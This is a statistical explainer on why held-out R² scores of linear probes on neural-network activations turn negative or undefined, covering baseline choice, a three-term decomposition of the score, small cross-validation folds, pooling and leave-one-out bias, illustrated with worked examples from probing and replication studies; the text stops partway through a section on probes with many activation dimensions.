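# Negative and undefined R² scores in linear probing: causes, interpretation and reporting

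## What a probe's R² measures and how it falls below zero

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a chosen quantity from the internal activations of a trained neural network. Researchers use probes to test whether a network carries information about that quantity, such as a city's location or a book's publication date. They usually score a numerical probe by its coefficient of determination, R², on data not used to fit it. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. Despite the square in its name, R² can be negative, with no lower limit, and on some test sets it has no finite value.

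Negative scores occur in ordinary research. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) probed every layer of TabICLv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, and found average scores of −0.157, −0.463 and −0.469 at the last three layers. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, replaces large negative scores with −1 and marks them as floored. A score like −0.469 can have several quite different causes, and what it can mean depends on the cause.

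### From activations to a score

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a classifier to each layer of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. The method then spread through research on language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes it as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. When the target is a number, the probe is a regression instead.

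In a well-known case with numerical targets, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, holds something like a map of the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the model one at a time and saved the activations at each name's last token (the last word or piece of a word) at every layer. Each layer gives a vector of d numbers per place, with d between 4,096 and 8,192 depending on the size of the model. They then trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these vectors, keeping the model's own weights frozen.

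The probe predicts the target as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, the intercept:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + c

Ordinary least squares finds the weights and intercept that minimize the sum of squared errors on the n training examples. Ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used, adds a penalty λ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to that sum to keep the weights small. The fitted probe then predicts the targets of m test examples that were not used in the fit, and R² compares those predictions with the true values. Gurnee and Tegmark obtained test R² scores at 60% of model depth ranging from 0.219, for places in New York City with the smallest Llama-2 model, to 0.911, for places around the world with the largest.

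*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) tested whether the output of a frozen image encoder still contained the positions of the ball and two paddles in a video game. For each of six encoders, the study fitted a weighted sum of 3,136 outputs to those positions on half of the game screens, then scored it on the other half. R² was between 0.832 and 0.985 on unaltered screens, so a linear readout could recover the positions well.

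If information about the test data leaks into the fit, the score will be too high. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which probed for places and dates in a similar way, chose the ridge penalty within the training set from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000. In its cross-validated analyses, it also estimated the scaling of the inputs from training data alone. Its probes include a fitted intercept, and whether a probe has one can determine the sign of R².

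### One minus a ratio of squared errors

For targets yᵢ, predictions ŷᵢ and an average target ȳ, the definition is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to that of a baseline that predicts the mean target, ȳ, for every example, regardless of the activations. If the probe's squared error is a tenth of the baseline's, R² is 0.9. If it is 1.45 times the baseline's, R² is −0.45. Because the probe's squared error can be arbitrarily large, R² has no lower bound. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* gives this as its reason for flooring R² at −1, noting that a probe's errors can be far larger than the variance of the target when it has to extrapolate.

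A probe's R² depends on the data as well as the probe, because the data set its denominator. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a raw score therefore has no fixed meaning as evidence, even when it is well above zero. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, then probed them for the studies' total precision. When the kind of data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score possible from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Of the range between the score from a few simple inputs and this best possible score, the probe recovered 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² did not show that the representation had got worse. An R² of zero is the score of a guess that uses no inputs, and a probe of a network that has computed nothing of interest may well score higher.

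When a probe predicts a pair of targets, such as latitude and longitude, the function that most Python users call, scikit-learn's *r2_score*, computes an R² for each and by default returns their unweighted average. If latitude scores 0.8 and longitude scores −0.4, the function returns 0.2, which hides the negative score.

### Why the training score cannot be negative

A least-squares probe with an intercept cannot have a negative R² on its own training data. One possible fit sets every weight to zero and the intercept to the mean training target, and its squared error is exactly the denominator of R². Least squares minimizes squared error, so the fitted probe's error cannot exceed that denominator, and R² cannot fall below 0. Gundersen's *Coefficient of Determination* gives this proof and shows that R² is exactly 0 in the limiting case where the inputs are constant, because the fit then predicts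 the mean training target for every example.

The argument also holds with a ridge penalty, provided that the intercept is not penalized. The constant predictor's weights are all zero, so it incurs no penalty and its total loss is just its squared error. The fitted probe minimizes total loss, so its squared error plus penalty cannot exceed that value.

It does not survive the loss of the intercept. Take a single activation with values −1, 0 and 1 and targets 10, 11 and 12. The best line through the origin has slope 1 and predicts −1, 0 and 1. Every prediction is 11 too low, so the squared errors sum to 363 against a baseline of 2, and R² is −180.5 on the very data that the probe learned from. With an intercept the fit would have been perfect. (The regression formula in Gurnee and Tegmark shows no intercept. With thousands of activation dimensions this often matters less than it does here,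 because some combination of them may be nearly constant and can stand in for one.)

The guarantee of a non-negative R² doesn't extend to new data. On the training examples, the fit's squared error is no larger than that of any constant prediction, but the test baseline is the mean of the test targets, which weren't used in the fit. Suppose an activation is unrelated to the target, and three training examples with activations 0, 1 and 2 happen to have targets 1, 3 and 2. Least squares fits the line ŷ = 1.5 + 0.5a, which has an R² of 0.25. If three new examples have the same activations but targets 2, 3 and 1, the line's squared error is 3.5 and the baseline's is 2, so R² is −0.75. The probe has no bug, but it learned a slope from noise, and the noise was different in the new examples.

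*The out-of-sample R^2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives the range of R² as 0 to 1 in the sample and minus infinity to 1 outside it. Gundersen concludes that R² can be negative only without linear regression or without an intercept. This is right for training scores, but a reader who applies it to held-out scores will look for a coding error that may not exist.

### Which average is the baseline?

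For held-out scoring, the baseline in the definition above can be the average target in either the test data (the test-mean baseline) or the training data (the training-mean baseline). Only the training mean is available when fitting a predictor without features.

scikit-learn uses the test mean. It could hardly do otherwise, since the function receives only the true test values and the predictions and never sees the training targets. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, ran into the consequences while reworking data from a psychology experiment with ratings on a nine-point scale. In one split the training ratings averaged 6.91, while the eleven test ratings averaged 8.73 and hardly varied. A simple model built on the training ratings scored −8.077 on those eleven. Simmons calls the test mean "a cheat", because one can compute it only from the answers that the model is trying to predict.

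Hawinkel and colleagues instead define the out-of-sample R² by comparing two predictors, one that uses the features and one that always predicts the training average. When n training examples and the test examples come from the same population, the expected squared error of the training average is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the target. At n = 100 the factor is 1.01, so the choice of baseline matters little on average over large random test sets, but it matters a great deal when the test average is far from the training average, as it was for Simmons.

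The two denominators differ by a simple amount. With m test examples,

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ_train)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ_test)² + m(ȳ_train − ȳ_test)²

R² computed against the training mean is never lower than R² computed against the test mean, because its denominator is at least as large. The two scores can even differ in sign. If the two means are half a standard deviation of the test targets apart, the training-mean baseline has 1.25 times the squared error of the test-mean baseline. A probe that scores −0.10 against the test mean then scores 1 − 1.10/1.25 = 0.12 against the training mean. This probe predicts better than the constant guess available before seeing the test targets, but the default function gives it a negative score because it uses the test mean.

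Papers do not always distinguish between the two baselines. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, describes the baseline as the training mean, but the formula subtracts the mean of the whole sample. Tipton studies leave-one-out testing, which holds out one example at a time, so the two means differ only slightly, but the difference is systematic. Žliobaitė and Tatti point out in *A note on adjusting R^2 for using with cross-validation* (2016) that predicting the training mean scores below zero in leave-one-out testing if the denominator uses the mean of the whole dataset.

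### Three terms inside the score

With the test-mean baseline, R² splits exactly into three parts, and the split explains most of what is puzzling about negative values. It needs three descriptions of the test predictions:

- r is the correlation between predictions and targets.
- k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the targets.
- b is the mean of the predictions minus the mean of the targets, in units of the targets' standard deviation.

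Write σ for the standard deviation of the targets, dividing by m, so that the predictions have standard deviation kσ. The mean squared error of any set of predictions equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the average error. The variance of a difference between two variables is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which here comes to σ² + k²σ² − 2rkσ². The average error is bσ in size. Adding its square and dividing everything by σ², which is the baseline's mean squared error, gives

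mean squared error / σ² = 1 + k² − 2rk + b²

Subtracting this from 1 leaves R² = 2rk − k² − b², and completing the square turns that into

R² = r² − (k − r)² − b²

Hydrologists use the same formula because their standard score for a river-flow model, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is R² with a test-mean baseline. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) credits the split to a 1988 paper by Murphy. In that literature, r² measures the strength of the linear relationship, (k − r)² is the conditional bias and b² is the unconditional bias. Both biases are subtracted, so predictions with correlation r can score no higher than r². They reach that score when their mean is right (b = 0) and their relative spread k equals r. The best spread is therefore smaller than that of the targets unless the correlation is perfect. For example,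 a probe with a correlation of 0.6 scores highest when the spread of its predictions is 0.6 times that of the targets.

The identity also explains the guarantee on training data. Least squares with an intercept leaves errors that average zero, so b = 0, and that are uncorrelated with the predictions, so k = r. Both deductions are then zero, and R² = r². Tipton likewise notes that the equality of R² and squared correlation restates the equations that least squares solves on its training data. Those equations no longer hold on new examples, so k can differ from r and b can differ from zero.

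#### Weak or reversed correlation

Without an offset, the score is k(2r − k). If r is zero, the score is −k², so any variation in the predictions lowers it. A probe that predicts noise with half the spread of the targets scores −0.25, and one that predicts noise with the full spread scores −1. An uninformative probe can reach zero only by predicting the test mean every time. An example in the documentation for tidymodels, a collection of packages for the statistical language R, shuffles a model's predictions of chemical solubility so that each compound gets another compound's prediction. The score falls to −1.01, which is about what the formula gives for r near 0 and k near 1.

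A negative r lowers R² further. In the standard example, from the scikit-learn documentation, the predictions are 3, 2 and 1 for targets of 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, which total 8, while the baseline predicts 2 each time and has a total squared error of 2. So R² = 1 − 8/2 = −3. In the identity, r = −1, k = 1 and b = 0, which gives 1 − 4 − 0 = −3. The predictions still contain complete information about the order of the targets, but in reverse.

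#### Predictions on the wrong scale

With r = 0.6, k = 1.5 and b = 0, the score is 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45. The predictions still order the data fairly well. If predictions and targets follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.6 means that the probe puts two randomly chosen examples in the right order about 70% of the time. The score is negative because the predictions vary too widely. If the true latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the probe's predictions have one of 30 degrees and a root-mean-square error of about 24 degrees. Always predicting the mean latitude would give an error of 20 degrees.

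Pulling each prediction 60% of the way back towards the mean would bring k down to 0.6 and lift the score to 0.36, with no new information about any place. The factor of 0.4 that remains is r/k, the slope of a regression of the targets on the predictions. Statisticians call it the calibration slope, and Tipton attributes the gap between squared correlation and held-out R² to its departure from 1. (Anyone who reads the 0.4 off the test data has used the test answers, so the improved 0.36 is no longer a held-out score. An honest repair would estimate the slope on a separate set of examples.)

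When b = 0 and the correlation r is positive, R² is negative once k, the ratio of the predictions' spread to the targets' spread, exceeds 2r. At r = 0.6, the predictions must have more than 1.2 times the spread of the targets, which is a rather large error. At r = 0.1, anything more than a fifth of the targets' spread is enough. A weak signal and a bad scale are separate faults, but when the signal is weaker, a less severe scale error can make R² negative.

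#### A constant offset

If every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount, the correlation and the spread do not change, and the error lowers R² only through b². A well-scaled probe with r = k = 0.8 would score 0.64. Shifting its predictions by 1.2 standard deviations of the target lowers the score to 0.64 − 1.44 = −0.80. In general, a probe with k = r goes negative when the offset, in those units, exceeds the correlation. The line through the origin that scored −180.5 earlier is an extreme case, because its correlation and spread were both perfect and its low score came entirely from the offset.

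Gurnee and Tegmark suspected an offset in one of their experiments. They trained probes to predict the release dates of songs, books and films, holding out one type at a time and testing on it. For the largest model, their error measure rose from 0.159 to 0.271 (chance is 0.5), but the rank correlation between predicted and true dates stayed high. Their explanation was that the types are not spread evenly over time, so a probe can order unfamiliar works correctly but still place them in the wrong years.

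Different combinations of r, k and b can give the same R², so readers can't infer the cause of a negative score from the score alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found an average R² of −0.469 at the last layer. On a single dataset, a probe with r = 0 and k = 0.68 would produce that score, with predictions uncorrelated with the target. So would a probe with r = 0.6 and k = 1.51, or one with r = k = 0.8 and an offset of 1.05 standard deviations, whose predictions track the target closely. Gupta and colleagues warn hydrologists about this ambiguity in comparisons of rival models. Reporting r, k and b removes it and takes little extra work, since all three come from the same targets and predictions as R².

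### Squared correlation and explained variance

Two other scores often stand in for R², sometimes under its name. Each amounts to the identity with some of the terms missing.

Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the errors' variance to the targets' variance. Computing the errors' variance subtracts their mean, which removes any constant offset and leaves r² − (k − r)², where r is the correlation between predictions and targets and k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the targets. Explained variance equals R² when the errors average zero. The scikit-learn documentation notes that explained variance does not account for systematic offsets and recommends R² in most cases. Explained variance can still be negative if the predictions correlate negatively with the targets or vary too widely.

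Squared correlation is r² alone, so it stays the same if one doubles every prediction, adds 50 to each or reverses all their signs. One can read it as the R² the predictions would have if one refitted their slope and intercept to the test targets, so it doesn't measure how accurate they are without that adjustment. R² is always at most the explained variance, which is at most r².

| Predictions | r | k | b | R² | Explained variance | Squared correlation |
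|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 for targets 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Good order, too much spread | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.36 |
| Well scaled, shifted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| −1, 0, 1 for targets 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 1 | −13.5 | −180.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise with the targets' spread | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so it discards more than squared correlation does, except that it keeps the sign. Gurnee and Tegmark gave their probes only the directions along which the activations vary most, and found that as they added directions, rank correlation on the test data rose much faster than R². They took this to mean that a few of these directions encode the order of places and dates, but that a probe needs many more parameters to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years. A low R²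 with a high rank correlation fits that account, but it would also fit a probe with a simple scaling problem, which k and b would reveal.

The squared correlation of a useless probe does not show how bad its predictions are. In the shuffled solubility data from tidymodels, the squared correlation is 0.00199 and R² is −1.01, so the predictions have almost no linear relation to the truth and about double the squared error of a constant guess. A zero correlation can occur with any R² of zero or below. An R² of zero also does not imply a zero correlation. By Tipton's formulas, a least-squares model whose expected held-out R² is zero has an expected squared correlation of about half the share of variance that its predictors explain in the population. If that share is 30%, the correlation is still close to 0.4.

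Software packages use the name R² for different quantities. By default, caret, a widely used R package for predictive modelling, squares the correlation between predictions and targets. Its manual, caret's *Measuring Performance*, says that this approach produces no negative values and calls such values "theoretically invalid". They are invalid for a squared correlation, but the traditional R², which is one minus a ratio of errors, is negative whenever the average predicts the targets better than the model does. The tidymodels page says that neither version measures accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the traditional formula, because that formula is the mean squared error on another scale.

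Research groups using Python and R can thus report opposite results from identical predictions. For the targets 1, 2, 3, the predictions 3, 2, 1 score −3 in scikit-learn and 1 in caret. Simmons also noticed the discrepancy and found it "perhaps concerning". R users can choose the traditional formula, which caret's *defaultSummary* documents as an option. The scikit-learn function is not symmetric and expects the true values first. Swapping the two arguments compares the error with the variance of the predictions instead of the targets, which replaces k with 1/k. For the probe with r = 0.6 and k = 1.5, this changes the score from −0.45 to 0.36.

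## Small test sets, cross-validation folds and the choice of baseline

Even the best possible predictor can have a negative R² on a small test set. Simmons illustrates this with coin flips. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should predict 0.5 for every flip, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If seven of the next ten flips land heads, the squared errors of that prediction add up to 2.5. Predicting the test mean of 0.7 for every flip gives squared errors that add up to 2.1, so R² = 1 − 2.5/2.1 = −0.19.

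On every test set, the mean of the test targets has the smallest squared error of any constant prediction. If the targets have population variance σ², the population mean has an expected squared error of σ² per example, while the mean of m test targets has (1 − 1/m)σ². The difference is 0.1% with 1,000 test examples and 20% with five.

Cross-validation can produce a test set of only five examples, which few researchers would choose. It divides the data into K parts, called folds, and holds out each fold in turn while fitting the probe to the rest, so every example is tested once. With 50 examples and ten folds, each test set has five. Many researchers then compute R² in each fold and report the average, called the fold-averaged R².

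### What a constant scores on a small fold

The handicap is easiest to calculate for a predictor that ignores the activations and always outputs the training mean. No predictor can do better without features, so this one should ideally score 0.

Let S be the sum of squared differences between the m test targets and their own mean, and let D be the difference between the test mean and the training mean. The squared error of the training mean is then S + mD², by the relation between the two denominators given earlier. So on a single fold

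R² = 1 − (S + mD²)/S = −mD²/S

which is never positive. Now suppose that the targets are independent draws from a normal distribution. D has variance σ²(1/m + 1/n), so mD² averages σ²(1 + m/n). S/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(m − 3) if m is greater than 3. The mean and the spread of a normal sample are independent, so the two averages multiply:

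expected R² = −(1 + m/n)/(m − 3)

With 100 examples in ten folds (m = 10, n = 90), the expected score is −0.16. With 50 examples in ten folds (m = 5, n = 45), it is −0.56. At m = 3 there is no finite expectation. Three targets nearly coincide often enough that the average score never settles, however many folds one adds. (Folds that hold a single example have no R² at all, a case for the later section on undefined scores.)

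The test mean's 20% advantage accounts for only half of the −0.56. Subtracting the ratio of the training mean's expected squared error to the test mean's from 1 gives 1 − 1.022/0.8 = −0.28. The other half arises because R² divides by S separately in each fold, and S is very small when a fold's targets lie close together, which makes the ratio very large. The median score is −0.15, but a minority of very low scores pulls the mean down to −0.56.

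Probes that have found a real signal suffer too. Suppose that a probe has exactly the right weights, that its predictions account for a share q of the variance of the targets, and that signal and noise are both normal. On a very large test set it scores q. On folds of m examples, a similar calculation gives an expected score of

1 − (1 − q)(m − 2 + 2q)/(m − 3)

For m = 5 and q = 0.5, the expected R² is exactly zero, so a perfectly fitted probe that accounts for half of the variance would appear, on average over folds of five examples, no better than a constant. With folds of ten, a probe that accounts for 16% of the variance has an average R² of about zero.

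Some published work uses test sets this small. *Band gap engineering in Al, Cu, N and Al/Cu Co-doped ZnO*, a study of thin films, used datasets of 12 to 20 samples, with two to four samples in each test set. It describes its large negative R² values as a statistical artifact of the tiny test sets rather than definitive evidence of poor predictions. The formula partly supports this reading, since even a constant prediction has no finite expected R² with two or three test samples. But although a good model could also get very low scores, such scores aren't evidence that the model is good. For that evidence, the study relies on its absolute errors, and one of its main figures, 0.056 electronvolts, excludes the outliers.

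### Adding up the errors first

The alternative to averaging the folds' scores is to compute a pooled R², which divides the model's total squared error across all folds by the baseline's total and subtracts the result from one. A fold whose targets lie close together then adds a small number to a large denominator, so its low variance has little effect on the score.

With pooling, the constant predictor still scores slightly below zero if the denominator uses the mean of the whole dataset. When a fold's average is δ above the overall mean, the average of the other K − 1 equal folds is δ/(K − 1) below it. The training mean therefore differs from the fold's average by δK/(K − 1), which is more than the overall mean does. For N examples split at random, the expected pooled score is −(2K − 1)/((K − 1)(N − 1)), whatever the distribution of the targets. The table compares this with the fold-averaged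 score for normal targets.

| Examples (N) | Folds (K) | Test examples per fold (m) | Fold-averaged R² | Pooled R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 | no finite value | −0.073 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | −0.556 | −0.043 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | −0.159 | −0.021 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | −0.074 | −0.023 |
| 500 | 5 | 100 | −0.013 | −0.005 |

At the size in the last row, either method works. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used ridge regression to predict the detection rates of 500 concepts from the 5,376-dimensional vectors that represent them in a language model. Its five-fold R² was 0.444, so a handicap of about 0.01 is too small to matter.

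#### Leaving out one example at a time

In leave-one-out cross-validation every fold holds one example, so researchers have to pool. Žliobaitė and Tatti showed that the training-mean predictor then scores exactly

1 − (N/(N − 1))²

where N is the size of the whole dataset. This is −0.23 for 10 examples and −0.02 for 100. The proof takes a few lines. Shift the targets so that they average zero. Removing target yᵢ leaves the others with an average of −yᵢ/(N − 1), so the prediction error is yᵢ + yᵢ/(N − 1), or yᵢN/(N − 1). Every error is N/(N − 1) times what it would be for the overall mean, and the ratio of squared errors is the square of that factor. The variance of the targets cancels.

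Their correction rescales the score so that the constant gets 0:

corrected R² = (R² − R²_naive)/(1 − R²_naive)

where R²_naive is the constant's score. With ten examples, a probe that scores −0.10 has a corrected score of (−0.10 + 0.235)/1.235 = 0.11. It predicted better than the training mean did, and the uncorrected score had the wrong sign. The correction amounts to replacing the overall mean in the denominator with the training mean for each held-out example.

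The constant's predictions also have a correlation of exactly −1 with the targets, because the average of the rest is slightly low whenever the held-out target is high. In the three-term identity, r = −1, k = 1/(N − 1) and b = 0, which gives the same score as the formula above. The squared correlation of the pooled predictions would therefore be 1, even though the predictor uses no activations. Tipton finds the same negative tendency in least-squares models. If the features carry no signal, the expected sum of cross-products between held-out predictions and targets is −σ² instead of zero, for any number of features.

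Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) named this effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. When they fitted ridge regressions to random features and random targets, the median leave-one-out R² was −0.016. They propose dropping one more example from each training set, chosen to bring the set's average target as close as possible to the overall average without passing it. This raised the median to −0.009. The change was also small on 19 real regression datasets, each cut down to 50 examples. The median R² stayed at 0.44 with all the features and rose from 0.15 to 0.17 with only two principal components.

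Austin and colleagues also warn that leave-one-out testing favours penalties that are too weak, because a heavily penalized model predicts values close to the training mean and so shows the reversed correlation most clearly. Their evidence comes from classifiers scored on how well they rank examples. A ridge probe whose penalty is chosen to minimize squared error is less affected, since the squared error on a held-out example is a fair estimate of the error for a training set of N − 1 examples. The distortion arises when that error is divided by the denominator of R², or when the predictions are scored by correlation.

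### A single predictor that scored −0.88

The experiment that Simmons reworked shows how much of this can happen with real data. Many laboratories had repeated a study of the sunk-cost effect, in which participants imagined holding a ticket, either paid for or free, to a football game on a freezing day and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they would be to go. A psychology paper, *Putting Psychology to the Test*, took the 15 laboratories with a statistically significant effect and regressed the ratings on whether the ticket had been paid for. The median R² was 0.051 on the full samples and −0.128 under ten-fold cross-validation, averaged over folds. The paper attributed the gap to overfitting.

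Simmons doubted this, because a line with one binary predictor can hardly overfit. The lowest score, −0.881, came from a sample of 113 participants at Koç University in Istanbul. The fold described earlier, which scored −8.077, contributes −0.81 to that average. The other nine folds average about −0.08, which is better than the roughly −0.13 that a constant would average on normal data with folds of this size.

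The model for the fold with the worst score in the sample was similar to the model for the first fold, which scored 0.019. It predicted 6.39 for a free ticket and 1.19 more for a paid one, compared with 6.66 and 1.15 more for the first fold. The difference in score came from the eleven held-out ratings. None was below 7, and they totalled 96 out of a possible 99, so their squared differences from their own mean add up to at most 4.2. The training mean was 1.8 points lower than the fold's mean, which adds about 36 to its squared error on the fold. With the training mean as the baseline, the same predictions would have scored at least 0.06. The model therefore did better than the training mean, which, unlike the fold's own mean, was available before the held-out ratings were seen.

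Simmons then repeated the analysis with three folds instead of ten. The score for the Koç sample rose from −0.881 to 0.027, and the scores for most of the 15 samples became positive. Each model was now trained on two-thirds of the data instead of nine-tenths, so if overfitting were the problem, the scores should have fallen. The benefit of larger test sets outweighed the loss of training data. In the two large samples among the 15, the ten-fold scores were already close to the full-sample R².

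Pooling also removed the extreme values. With ten folds and pooled errors, the lowest score among the 15 samples was −0.151 and the median was −0.031. Simmons reports this in a footnote but says that pooling is the right method, and attributes the original choice to scikit-learn, which scores each fold separately. The negative median means that in the typical sample the model still predicted slightly worse than the overall mean, which is not so surprising for an effect that accounts for 5% of the variance before any allowance for fitting.

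Simmons tested for overfitting directly by comparing the sizes of the errors on training and held-out data, which requires no baseline. The errors were nearly identical. The mean absolute error was slightly larger on held-out ratings, by at most 0.06 points on the nine-point scale, while the root-mean-square error was slightly smaller on held-out ratings in 13 of the 15 samples. Least squares should fit new data slightly worse than its training data, so the smaller root-mean-square error looks like another effect of small folds. If Simmons averaged the root-mean-square errors of the separate folds, the result would be slightly too low, because the average of several square roots is less than the square root of the average. With folds of eleven, the shortfall is about 2%, roughly enough to cancel the expected increase. Mean absolute error does not have this problem. The results on both measures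 are hard to reconcile with serious overfitting.

### Held-out R² as a comparison of two predictors

Whether an estimate of R² is too low depends on what it is meant to estimate. Hawinkel and colleagues propose comparing a predictor that uses the features with one that always predicts the training mean, both fitted to the same n training examples. Each has an expected squared error on a new example, averaged over all the training sets of size n that could have been drawn. R² is one minus the feature-based predictor's expected error divided by the mean predictor's expected error.

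This gives zero a fixed meaning, because the constant predictor scores exactly 0 whatever the test set size. It also makes R² a property of a fitting procedure at a given sample size n, rather than of one particular set of weights, so R² can change with n even if the network and the target stay the same.

The constant's expected error can be calculated without cross-validation by multiplying the variance of the target by the factor (n + 1)/n given earlier. Hawinkel and colleagues' pooled estimator therefore divides the cross-validated mean squared error over all examples by the product of this factor and the sample variance (with n − 1 in its denominator). They compared it with two fold-averaged estimators, one that divides each fold's error by a baseline computed from the training folds and one that divides it by the variance of the held-out fold.

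For the comparison, they simulated datasets with a single normally distributed feature and normal noise of variance 1. They generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of size (20, 30, 50 or 100 examples) and true slope (0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5). They made predictions using ordinary least squares with ten-fold cross-validation. To find the true R² in each setting, they fitted the model to 5,000 further datasets and tested each fit on 10,000 new examples.

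The pooled estimator was unbiased and varied little. Averaging fold scores computed with the held-out variance gave highly variable results that were "dramatically downward biased" in the smaller samples, and some of the bias remained at 100 examples. The fold formula explains this, because splitting 20 or 30 examples into ten folds leaves only two or three in each, and the expected score is not finite for folds that small. Hawinkel and colleagues also divided the held-out sum of squares by m − 1 instead of m, which makes the bias smaller. For a constant predictor with 100 examples, that change alone moves the expected score from −0.16 to −0.04.

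Averaging the per-fold R² scores with the training baseline gave estimates that varied little but were too low when the signal was weak. Each fold also divides by an estimated variance here, and the reciprocal of that estimate is too large on average. This inflates the error ratio by a few percent, which matters when the ratio is near 1 but has little effect when it is near 0. The pooled estimator avoids this because its numerator and denominator come from the same targets, and their correlation was close to 1 when the feature had no predictive value.

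A single feature is a long way from a probe with thousands of activation dimensions. Hawinkel and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 features, of which at most ten mattered, and 30 to 100 examples, using elastic net, a penalized regression that sets many weights to zero. There the pooled estimate was somewhat too low when the signal was strong and the samples were larger. Each model in cross-validation learns from fewer examples than the full dataset holds, and with so many features the missing examples make a difference. They recommend more folds as the remedy, which pooling makes safe and fold-averaging would make worse. (They also derive a standard error for the pooled estimate, which matters when deciding whether a score differs from zero.)

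Averaging over folds can still be the right choice when the folds are meaningful groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives the example of a classifier that is right 90% of the time on a fold of 10 cases and 80% of the time on a fold of 90. The average accuracy is 85% and the pooled accuracy is 81%. According to the guide, pooling describes a random held-out case, while averaging describes a random group. A researcher who holds out one continent at a time may well want each continent to count equally. For R², it is then better to report each group's score separately, because a single group with little spread can dominate the average, as one fold did at Koç University.

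### The case for each baseline

Whether to pool and which mean to use are separate choices. Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) defend the test mean in *Beware of R2*, written for chemists who predict the properties of molecules from their structure. They argue that every quantity in the formula should come from the test data because this is simpler and more consistent. The test mean also gives the lowest possible R², which makes it the cautious choice. Anyone with the predictions and the true values can also compute the score without access to the training set. The statistics program JMP, like scikit-learn, uses the mean of the held-out data.

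Using the training mean as the baseline can also inflate a model's score. *Chemometric QSAR Modeling and In Silico Design of Antioxidant NO Donor Phenols* points out that this version of R² rises as the test values move away from the training mean. If the training and test means differ by two standard deviations of the test targets, the training-mean baseline has five times the squared error of the test-mean baseline, so a probe that scores 0 against the test mean scores 0.8 against the training mean. Such a probe may have learned only that the test targets are higher on average, and nothing about the differences among them. Whether 0.8 is a fair score depends on what the probe is for.

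On the other hand, the training mean is a guess someone could really make, so a score of zero against it marks the point where the features start to help. Teachers and researchers use this version too. For example, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Statistical Sommelier* (2017) defines the test-set R² with the training mean. A third option divides the mean squared error on the test set by the variance of the training targets, so an unusually narrow or distant test set can't change the denominator. *Beware of Unreliable Q2!* (Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni, 2016) sets out four mathematical principles for such scores and finds that, of five versions used in chemistry, only this third option satisfies them all.

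For small random test sets, the argument for the training mean seems stronger. The test mean does provide the caution that Alexander and colleagues value, but on a fold of five it gives an expected R² of −0.56 even when nothing is wrong with the predictor, and a reader cannot tell that score from one produced by a faulty probe. On a large random test set the two versions nearly agree, and the convenience of the test mean is a good enough reason to use it.

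The choice of baseline doesn't affect some comparisons. If two probes, say from different layers, make predictions for the same test examples, the difference between their R² scores is the difference between their squared errors divided by a shared denominator. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of investment forecasts, notes that the sign of this difference is the same with either baseline. Root-mean-square error needs no baseline, which Alexander and colleagues count as an advantage. They also show that R² depends on the range of the data. In their example, adding points over a wider range, with exactly the same errors, raised R² from 0.49 to 0.79.

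Pooling and a training-mean baseline remove the handicap described here, but scores can still be negative. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used both in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*. From survey data on 2,121 families, collected up to a child's ninth year, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 with five-fold cross-validation. The median R² was 0.03, and 31% of the outcomes scored zero or less. Small folds can't explain those scores, because always predicting the training mean would have scored exactly 0. The median was −0.03 for outcomes that interviewers recorded, which had at most 500 families each, and Cantrell and colleagues suggest the smaller samples may be the reason.

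## Few training examples and many activation dimensions

The calculations for small folds assumed that the probe had exactly the right weights, but a real probe has to estimate d weights from n training examples. When n is not much larger than d, the estimates can be so poor that held-out R² falls far below zero, even on a very large test set. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) reports this problem in a pilot experiment on TD-MPC2, a network that learns to predict and control simulated robots. Probes fitted without a penalty to its 768-dimensional internal state had strongly negative R² for some of the quantities tested.

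### How an unpenalised probe fits noise

To match n training targets exactly, a probe's weights must satisfy n linear equations in d unknowns. If d is at least n, these equations almost always have a solution, and the training R² is then 1 even if the targets are random numbers. An intercept adds one unknown, so n − 1 dimensions are then enough.

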